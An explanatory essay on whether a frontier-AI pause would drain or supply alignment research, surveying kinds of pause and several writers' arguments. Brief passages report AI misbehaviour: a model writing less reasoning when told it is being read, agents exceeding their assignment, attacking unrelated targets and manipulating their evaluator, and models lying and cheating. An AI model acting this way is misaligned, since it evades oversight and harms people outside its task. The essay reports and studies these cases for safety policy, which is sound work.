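# Would a pause on frontier AI keep or drain the people, money and computing power behind alignment research?

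## What a pause would restrict and what alignment research depends on

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It needs skilled people, money, computing power and access to capable models. Much of each is concentrated in the few companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A pause is a halt or strict limit on making frontier models more capable, either adopted voluntarily by a company or imposed by a government through law or treaty. Many who favour a pause want it partly to give alignment research time to catch up, but it would restrict the same companies that do much of that research.

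Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, or cheaper to train. An example is reworking the mathematical operations that a chip performs so that the same chips can train a larger model. Alignment research includes finding out why a model writes down less of its reasoning when it is told that someone is reading, and whether training can fix this. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, testers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote down much less in this situation. Researchers read this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour. Some work is both capabilities and alignment research. For example, a method that gets a model to follow long instructions faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell.

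### One experiment and what it needs

The Astra question could become a research project along the following lines. The details are invented, but the steps are ordinary ones.

A researcher wants to know whether extra training would make a model reason as openly when it is watched as when it is not. She and two colleagues spend a few weeks writing 500 tasks, each in two versions that differ only in whether the model is told that someone is reading. So far the project has needed only staff, whose salaries a company pays out of revenue and investors' money, a university largely out of grants, and a nonprofit mostly out of donations.

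Next the team runs the model 20 times on each version of each task, because its answers vary between attempts. These 20,000 runs are inference, which means running a trained model without changing it. Outsiders pay by the token, a fragment of a word that models read or write. If each run produces 5,000 tokens, the runs cost $2,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million tokens. Company staff don't pay this, but their runs use chips that could be serving customers.

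Access may be an obstacle at this stage, though money hardly is. This experiment needs the full log of a model's reasoning, and companies often show customers only a summary. Company staff can read the full log, but an outside team needs a special arrangement. Without one, the team has to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify, and that model may not show the same behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

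If the effect is real, the team examines the model's internal activity to see what changes when the model expects a reader, retrains a copy with rewards for full reasoning, and repeats all 20,000 runs. Retraining an existing model in this way is called post-training, and it requires a block of chips. Both the examination and the retraining require access to internals, which is the ability to read or change a model's parameters and activity. Inside a company, a manager has to give the chips to the alignment team over other teams. Outside a company, the team rents chips with grant money or borrows time on a university or government cluster. The team spends the last weeks looking for flaws in the result (the model may now write at length but leave out whatever matters) and writing it up, which again requires money for salaries.

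These inputs are poor substitutes for one another. Money can buy chips and hire people, but not provide access to the internals of a closed model whose owner refuses to share them. A pause could therefore leave alignment research with plenty of one input and too little of another, and which one runs short depends a good deal on the kind of pause.

### Kinds of pause

Five kinds of pause recur in the proposals. Anyone running experiments depends heavily on whether existing models stay usable. The simplest versions of the five kinds differ as follows.

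| Kind of pause | May companies still run and sell existing models? | May anyone retrain them? |
|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own training | Yes | Yes, unless the company halts post-training too |
| A cap on training computation | Yes, unless the rule also covers deployment | Depends on whether later training counts towards the cap |
| A limit on capability | Yes, below the limit | Yes, if the result stays below the limit |
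| A rule on how companies divide computing power | Yes, with a larger share of the chips | Yes, though retraining for capabilities uses up a capped share |
| A limit on chips | Yes | Yes, on the chips that exist |

A company that pauses voluntarily can choose which work to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed only the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the company's other research continued. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. A pause this narrow does not affect payroll or sales, and it frees any chips the company had set aside for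 the run. Outsiders can check little of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original start date and the delay.

Training caps limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Engineers estimate the total as roughly six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the ceiling of 10^25 that PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes. The group's plan would also restrict models with more than 10^12 parameters and models expected to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Today's frontier models are well past GPT-4, so on a plain reading the plan would restrict even retraining one, unless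 its developer could guarantee safety. An international agency would have to approve deployments too.

Whether a cap would restrict the experiment described above therefore depends on what other measures come with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate powers, because once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training comes too late and a government would have to control how people run the model. Caps also become less effective as better methods get more capability out of the same computation. The paper's plan for a late, emergency halt therefore also bans some research on algorithms, and the paper lists tracking key researchers as a possible measure. A pause that severe would directly restrict people as well as computing power.

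A capability limit restricts models based on what they can do, regardless of how much computation went into them. Amodei prefers this approach, and would have government block the training or deployment of models that pass set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. On OpenAI's test set, this average is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to resolve open mathematics problems. If OpenAI uses natural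 logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a floor for this number and not to go below it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He has not said what the floor should be. Training after the pretraining stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not restrict post-training, whether for alignment or capabilities research. A limit that also tested finished models could block some retraining experiments, because a retrained copy can be more capable than the original.

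Rules on how companies divide their computing power are the newest of the five, and the only kind that could reserve any of it for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes making companies disclose what their chips do, having an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and then capping the share that goes to capabilities research. In its hypothetical example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, and a cap on capabilities research would not oblige a company to use any of it for safety, but a safety-compute floor would set a minimum share for safety research. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests a minimum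 of a quarter of a company's computing power once models reach a set score on an index of capability.

Limits on chips act at the earliest stage of AI development. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which could work without controlling the chips already in use. Alignment researchers would keep the chips they have but compete with everyone else for a stock that no longer grows. Milder chip limits already exist, but they are not pauses. Since 19 November the United States has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. (One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.) That rule slows Chinese companies but does not slow frontier development in the United States.

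Two other measures are often discussed alongside these. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve its successors for some weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is trying one of 14 days, with safety work exempt in both cases. Under a release delay, the company keeps building but holds finished models back from the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as slowing AI, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. A release delay would still affect alignment research, because outside researchers would wait longer for the newest models while company staff already had them.

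### Where things stand in December 2026

The pauses so far have been partial and self-imposed. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and OpenAI held back its largest training run for some weeks in the summer. The leaders of both companies say publicly that the industry should slow down, and Business Standard lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who backed Amodei's September essay. None of this amounts to a call to stop, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also warns that American competition law may treat a deal between companies to slow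 down as an agreement to restrict output. No government has ordered a halt. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Some bills in Congress go further. One from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would make companies suspend advanced AI work until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Another would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, and was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's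 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but what they will do about AI is "as yet unclear", according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence on pauses comes from short, voluntary ones, while the arguments are mostly about long, compulsory ones. A pause's effects also have to be compared with what would have happened without it. Alignment budgets may grow during a pause but end up smaller than they would have been if the companies had kept growing faster. Total resources may also stay the same but change hands, as when a researcher leaves a company for a university and loses access to the internals of the model she was studying. The question is therefore whether a pause would make each input to alignment research (people, money, computing power and access) rise, fall or change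 hands.

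## The case that a pause would drain alignment research

People who expect a pause to drain alignment research argue that researchers learn most from experiments on the most capable models, so freezing those models would slow the learning. Frontier companies pay for much of the work, they add, and can afford to because investors expect the companies to grow. If growth stopped, they expect money and people to move elsewhere, including to developers who ignore the pause and care less about safety. Those developers would keep improving their models, so alignment research would be further behind at the end of the pause than at the start.

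Different people have argued for different links in this chain, and some of them would support a pause of the right kind.

### Weaker models and hidden development

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the argument about models in 2023, during an online debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises the debate and quotes a long passage from her essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

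Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers build one, watch how it fails and correct it. A pause at the level of GPT-4, then the newest model, would let researchers keep correcting a model she thought they could already align fairly well, but they would not see how more capable models fail. As evidence she pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to test and relied on theory and toy experiments. In her view this work was mostly wrong and left behind ideas that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan, who also took part in the debate, objected that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, written in that period, got some things right and even described something like the direction the field later took. The comparison is also imperfect because researchers before 2020 had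 no capable models, whereas most kinds of pause would leave them every model already built.

Belrose also expected a pause to push AI development out of sight. In the passage that Alexander quotes, she predicts illegal labs that rent training hardware abroad, and a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to companies in countries without a pause. That brain drain would not directly take anyone away from alignment research, but the most capable models would then be built where few alignment researchers work. The field could keep its staff and still lose access to those models. She also expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it improved capabilities, which would slow safety research much as the American drug regulator slows medical research.

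She also worried about what would happen when the pause ended. She assumed that governments would restrict training but let chips keep improving. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years. Companies could then train far larger models as soon as the pause ended, and alignment researchers would face one big jump in capability instead of several small steps they could learn from. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang.

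Parts of this argument are out of date. PauseAI's plan still sets its limit at GPT-4, so Belrose's objection applies to it almost unchanged. But a pause that started today and left existing models in use would give researchers much more capable models to work with, including ones that misbehave in ways worth studying. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* recounts Amodei's description of one example, an episode involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In his account, a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond their assignment, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was assessing them.

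People disputed the point even in 2023. Alexander asked only a handful of alignment researchers, but they told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, likewise argued that people could learn "a huge amount" about alignment from the models of its time. The part of Belrose's argument that still stands is that the next model may fail in ways that today's models don't, and researchers can't study those failures until someone builds it.

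### The surgical pause

If research on more capable models teaches more, the timing of a pause matters a great deal. Alexander calls a pause planned around this a "surgical pause". He contrasts it with the immediate six-month pause that thousands of people asked companies for in a 2023 open letter. Nobody in the debate would defend that version. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have changed little.

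A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models they can safely experiment on. It lasts slightly less time than the pausing side's lead over the nearest rival who would keep going. In Alexander's example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years.

*Slowing AI* points out that a leading lab that uses up its lead now can't use it later. Suppose that a month of research on nearly dangerous models is as useful as three months on today's. A company with a six-month lead would then get the equivalent of six months of today's research by pausing now, or eighteen by waiting until its models are nearly dangerous. The ratio is invented, and it would be lower for research that takes years however good the models are, such as finding out that a theory is wrong.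 But if the ratio is well above one, an early pause loses most of the research the lead could have made possible, even if no researcher leaves and no budget shrinks.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists an extreme version of this argument among the possible arguments against slowing down: get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Alexander does not oppose pausing and was willing to consider a surgical pause, or one that lasts until regulators are ready. He wrote that a lot depends on whether better models really make alignment research easier. He also recognized that, in practice, nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how big the lead is.

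The lead now looks smaller than in his example. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Alexander's rule, one company acting alone could stop for a few months at most, and all the American companies together for less than a year. If Anthropic's lead is three months, its six-week delay uses up about half of it.

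Some proposals are designed so that nobody has to guess when to pause. Amodei prefers a capability limit, which NDTV Profit describes as a system of checkpoints, so the timing of a stop would depend on test results. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes spreading as much progress as was made in 2025 over five to ten years, starting as soon as possible, so that alignment researchers would keep getting better models at a pace they could follow.

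### Incentives during a pause

A newer version of the case comes from antra, a pseudonymous alignment researcher and a main contributor at Anima Labs. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post from August, reports a conversation between antra and a supporter of a pause, who ended it warier of pausing but still wanted to keep the option. Much of the conversation concerns Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, force companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

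Antra calls the hope of doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream" and gives four reasons. Anyone who secretly broke the pause could gain enormous power. AI is also unusually hard to contain because it is useful in secret, whereas weapons of mass destruction have little everyday use and benefit a state only if it reveals them. A pause would be almost impossible to end politically, and people can foresee this when they decide whether to comply. Finally, a pause would push AI systems to treat humans as adversaries, which might rule out alignment methods that would otherwise work. Antra doubts that anyone could regulate the training of new models for more than three or four years before someone broke the rules.

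In the comments, antra adds that people would be trying to solve alignment with worse incentives and weaker tools, while the threat grew almost as fast as before. Investors currently put little into alternatives to large-scale training, such as better model architectures, because they expect the frontier companies to win. antra expects that if a pause held those companies back, the alternatives would become worth funding and "armies" of capable people would take them up. The work would need billions of dollars and many megawatts of power, which antra thinks a developer could conceal.

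Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre, which is true but doesn't answer a claim about research that needs far less. A better reply was that companies already pursue efficiency wherever it is profitable, so banning larger runs wouldn't necessarily make it more profitable. Antra can answer that small developers stay out today because the largest companies would beat them, and a pause would change that. But a secret lab can't openly sell what it makes. Another reply was that talented people can do well by finding clever uses for existing models, so they don't need to join a secret project.

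Antra also doubts that more funding would solve alignment during a pause. In antra's experience, laboratory results are "extremely misleading", and researchers have to see how a method works in the world. One supporter of a pause answered that researchers could still experiment, developing a method on one model and testing it on more capable ones up to a capability ceiling. This commenter thought the value of a pause depends on whether alignment work on one model transfers to the next. If it does, a pause gives researchers time to find good methods, and if it doesn't, the outlook is terrible with or without a pause. The commenter didn't know whether years of experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have produced methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Antra asked who would spread the findings and argued that any new method must be cheap and convincing enough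 for developers who defy the pause to adopt it.

Antra's probability argument is weaker. Antra claims that a plan like Plan A needs so many things to go right that a single real flaw would make it fail. If a plan has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, all five succeed 33% of the time. But as a commenter noted, the steps aren't independent, because a world serious enough to agree to a pause is also more likely to enforce it well. If the same cause decided all five steps, the plan's chance of success would be 80%.

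The post's writer calls the conversation casual and not especially rigorous, and antra supports the predictions with experience and reasoning more than data. Part of the disagreement is about values, since antra would accept some futures in which humans no longer hold power. The points about secrecy and politics don't depend on that view, but they apply to a pause run by governments. Antra doesn't object to companies restraining themselves and expects a small benefit from it.

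### Money that depends on growth

The economic part of the case is a reconstruction, because none of the writers here sets it out in full. Investors' money helps pay for safety teams. Investors value frontier companies largely for what future models will earn, and a pause would delay those earnings or put them in doubt. A company that found it harder to raise money would look for savings, and alignment research that doesn't help sell a product would be easy to cut.

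Several writers have made parts of this argument. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* says that pausing for careful alignment research "looks like economic suicide" to companies that see trillions of dollars in potential value. That is a reason for a company to resist a pause, but weaker evidence of what would happen to its safety team during one. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* raises the worry that angry employees would leave a paused company and speed up its competitors, though its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves. It recommends keeping capabilities researchers happy during the pause, which could be expensive for the same company that pays for alignment research.

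Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that others compete on safety too. If this works as he intends, commercial success gives Anthropic influence over its rivals as well as money, and a company that stopped growing could lose some of both.

Some money outside the companies depends on the same growth. Anthropic employees have said they will give away billions of dollars, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that this money is not guaranteed, because the company's valuation could plummet if an AI bubble burst. A pause that hurt the share price could therefore shrink both company budgets and donations. Investors have not reacted badly to restraint so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI. But that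 delay was short and did not restrict sales, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long halt.

### The claims to test

The case rests on the following factual claims, which are partly independent. For example, a pause could leave every budget intact and still fail if researchers learned little about later models from studying frozen ones.

1. Alignment methods developed on existing models transfer poorly to more capable ones.
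2. Important alignment experiments need training runs or access that a pause would forbid, and an exemption for safety research would either be slow to use or let capabilities research through.
3. Many researchers would leave the field, or move to developers outside the pause, if their employer stopped building frontier models.
4. Companies would cut their safety teams if growth slowed.
5. Companies could not, or would not, move many of the staff and chips freed by a pause to alignment research.
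6. Donors and governments would not replace the lost company money.
7. Universities and nonprofits could not make up for the lost work, because they lack the necessary access and computing power.
8. Capabilities research would continue in secret or abroad, fast enough to use up most of the time a pause gained.

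## The case that a pause would leave alignment research better supplied

People who expect a pause to help alignment research make three arguments. Some say it would free people and chips that now go to capabilities research. Others say governments could write the rules so that companies keep earning money and have to spend some of their computing power on safety. Others care most about time, and would accept a field with fewer resources if it had decades to work. A fact that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others. If companies used every freed chip to serve customers, for example, nobody could count on resources moving to alignment on their own, but a rule that reserved chips for safety would look more useful.

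### Freeing people and chips

In any given month a company has a fixed number of chips and researchers. A chip training a more capable model can't also run an alignment experiment, and an engineer who is good at retraining models could do it for either capabilities or alignment research. If capabilities research stops, the argument goes, the company has people and chips to spare, and alignment is an obvious use for them.

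Joe Carlsmith comes close to this argument in an essay on capability restraint, his term for any deliberate slowing or stopping of AI development. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He writes that a company that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down to work on safety for as long as it stays in front, or drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A company that dropped out could still do safety research for everyone's benefit, and he thinks it could probably put more of its resources into that work than before.

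The alignment team at such a company would have more chips, but its models would soon be older than its rivals', which is the tradeoff Belrose objected to. Safety teams could also have less money despite getting a larger share of the budget, for example if their share rose from 10% to 20% but the budget fell by more than half. Carlsmith is describing a company that stops because it is worried about safety, and one that stops because a law forces it to may use its chips for something else.

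Amodei asks for time more than for staff or chips. In his September essay he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even one or two more years to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. He would use the time for alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model), more testing and better operations at the companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

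Amodei and Belrose agree that researchers learn from capable models. Belrose was writing about GPT-4 and Amodei about the models of autumn 2026, so each could be right about their own time. Amodei also worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that counts as a critical level of capability, one or two extra years would at least double the time left to prepare.

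But his plan would free few people or chips. Amodei says that pacing means companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model, not that they halt training or technical progress. Most capabilities researchers would presumably keep their jobs and chips. He would place outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. They could verify that a company kept a promise to move staff or chips to alignment, but the company would have to make that promise first.

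One or two years is also much longer than any delay companies have tried or Amodei has proposed for law. According to modelling that Lifland reports, Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day trial would delay it by about two weeks, and only if the company kept up the practice. Anthropic could not get a year by using up its lead either. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be worth less than a month by then, which is enough time to finish an experiment but hardly enough to retrain a capabilities engineer. Amodei's one or two years would need several companies to slow down together, which is the second step of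 his plan.

### Writing safety work into the rules

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats how companies use the resources freed by a slowdown as a choice for whoever writes the rules. Its proposals start from the observation that a slowdown leaves companies with computing power they can no longer use to develop frontier models. Companies can earn money with it by running existing models for customers, or they can use it to study and manage the risks of their systems.

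The simplest pause on the group's list would make companies use all their computing power for outside customers. Sales would still help pay salaries, but chips not serving customers would have to sit idle, so a company's alignment team would have nothing to run experiments on. The group sees this rule as a stopgap. It would like to reserve some computing power for safety even then, but expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. Its next option would require companies to devote a minimum share to outside customers, such as 70%, and another to safety research, such as 25%, leaving about 5% for everything else.

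One kind of pause would therefore severely hamper alignment research while another would leave it well supplied, though both stop or slow frontier development and both let the company keep selling. This is a good answer to the claim that pauses in general drain the field. It only partly answers the worry about investors' money, and customers might lose interest in models that stopped improving.

Other rules on the list would affect different inputs. One would let companies use only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine, to do or assist AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat. Without the exemptions, alignment researchers would keep their chips and colleagues but have to use older AI assistants.

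Another rule would cap the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies could keep building as long as they stayed under the cap, which would give them a reason to pay for expensive safeguards, such as close monitoring of their own agents. The group warns that this might do little for long-run alignment research. A company that has to pass an assessment next month will fund work that helps it pass rather than a theory that might take ten years to develop.

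A rule can also give researchers extra time too early. If companies may spend only a fixed share of their computing power on capabilities, most of the added time comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety work. Alexander's surgical pause rests on the same reasoning. Even so, Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would have them resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

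The group calls its ideas tentative and says it spent most of a week working them out. They show that a pause can include a supply of computing power for alignment research, but not whether a legislature would include one or whether companies would use it well.

### Years over resources

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wants a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban large training runs (above 10^24 FLOP) and some research on algorithms, but people could keep using today's AI. They accept that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but consider the alternative far worse.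 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Scher and colleagues do not think that developers are on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. They give several reasons:

- Nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. An automated process sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and nobody can read off why the model made a choice or adjust the numbers to give it a particular goal.
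- Developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still word a request so that a model produces what its developer tried to prevent, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.
- The hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

The last reason is the most important for the dispute with Belrose, because engineers can learn only from failures that people survive.

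If all this is right, a pause might be worthwhile even if alignment research lost most of its company money and chips, because that research wasn't going to succeed anyway. A toy model from the wider debate shows how that could be true. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of them side by side, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four lines of thought that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If superintelligence is 26 years away and something brings it two years closer, there isn't time to finish those four lines, and the field fails even if it completes the other 900 person-years.

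Resources matter little in this model once there is enough time. Its creator guesses that a real field would be wasteful and might need 1,800 people for ten years to produce the 900 useful person-years. Spread over 26 years, the same effort would take about 700 people. A field that size could lose a lot of money and still finish, but no amount of money would complete a 25-year line of thought during a two-year pause. All of this assumes that alignment contains such lines of thought, and nobody knows whether it does or how long they would be.

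Company research may also be valuable even if it is not on track. Part of MIRI's complaint is that the research won't be ready in time, and a long pause would remove that deadline. Work that would come too late in a race could be very valuable during a 20-year halt, and it would then be a pity to have lost the people doing it.

Much depends on whether AI systems could do the research themselves, since they might do 25 years' worth of human thinking in much less time. Scher and colleagues design their treaty to take effect before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such AI could produce a substantially superhuman successor within months or a few years. A system that could do alignment research alone could probably do capabilities research too, so the treaty would deliberately give up the best research assistants. The lying and cheating that they describe in current models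 is another reason to doubt such assistants, which might produce results that only look sound. Lifland, who also wants a long slowdown, calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous". Even allowing for those plans, he doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

Carlsmith puts much more hope in AI systems as researchers, because he finds human researchers too scarce and too slow. He thinks the key purpose of restraint is to make room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research that AI systems carry out. He also doubts that a ban could last for decades, because many countries and companies could develop dangerous AI, a new government can withdraw from a treaty, and it is hard to verify that nobody is working on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues, who share some of these worries,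 estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Carlsmith, however, gives a reason to think an agreement could hold. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country does better to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each country does best by matching the other, so when both are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. This reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

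A commenter on MIRI's report agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it must. The commenter argued that if alignment can be solved sooner, the speed of research in the meantime matters, and a ban on AI research would slow it badly. Besides time, researchers need computing power, money and talented colleagues, and they benefit from smarter AI systems both as assistants and as subjects for experiments. The commenter suggested working out what people can do safely, then studying the most capable models that carry very little risk.

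A second commenter thought the body running the treaty could deal with this. If a government's safety researchers ran out of computing power, they could ask for more, and the body could have a data centre built for them once independent researchers had confirmed the need. That seems workable for a few large, well-defined projects, but it would be slow for a small team that wants to try an unusual idea at short notice. The same commenter expected AI developed over the next one to three years to help researchers a great deal without becoming fundamentally smarter, but thought that building AI to do whole research projects would be unacceptably dangerous.

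The first commenter's objection seems right about resources. MIRI's argument is a good one for having more years, but it doesn't show that a year with few researchers and little computing power is as useful as a year with plenty. The other inputs stop mattering much only if the bottleneck is slow, sequential thinking, and even then the researchers need funding.

### Points of disagreement

Belrose and MIRI both expect more capable models to fail in ways that today's models don't. Belrose concludes that researchers need to see those models, while MIRI concludes that nobody should build them yet. Amodei and Carlsmith take a middle position. Both want development to continue in stages, with safety work catching up at each one. A lot also depends here on whether alignment methods transfer from one generation of models to the next. If they don't, MIRI's treaty would leave researchers studying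 the wrong systems for decades, and the staged approach would need a long stop at every stage.

The arguments also differ on what companies would do if left to themselves. The argument that a pause would drain alignment research assumes they would cut safety teams to save money. The argument that it would free people and chips assumes they would do roughly the opposite. The AI Futures Project relies on neither prediction because it would require companies to meet a minimum, but regulators would have to be able to tell whether a company had met it. MIRI's argument depends least on company behaviour, though someone would still have to employ alignment researchers for a very long time.

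The length of the pause changes which losses matter. A pause of one or two years, Amodei's figure, would leave little time to train new researchers, so the companies' existing staff and equipment would be hard to replace. Over several decades, universities could train a new generation and governments could build laboratories. A sudden loss of company staff would then do less harm, but a slow decline in funding or public interest could do more.

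Finally, a pause could be worthwhile even if it drained alignment research, depending on how much was left. Carlsmith offers a rough test. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks, so that each year of delay means another year of exposure to them. Delay is then still worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be quite easy for some years, though perhaps not for decades. If a well-supplied field could take four points a year off the risk, and a pause left it a quarter as productive, it would still take off one. The pause would fail the test if the work nearly stopped, or if secret projects added risk as fast as researchers removed it.

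## Whether researchers would stay in the field

Few people do alignment research, and it would nearly stop if a pause drove most of them away. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) compared investment in safety jobs at the big AI companies to a rounding error. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the newest count. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

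Glass.ai made the count because the companies wouldn't supply one. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work, and included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software flaws for a reward. Its definition of safety also covered keeping systems secure and protecting users' mental health, so some of the 373 don't do alignment research. But a search of public profiles also misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but declined to give their own.

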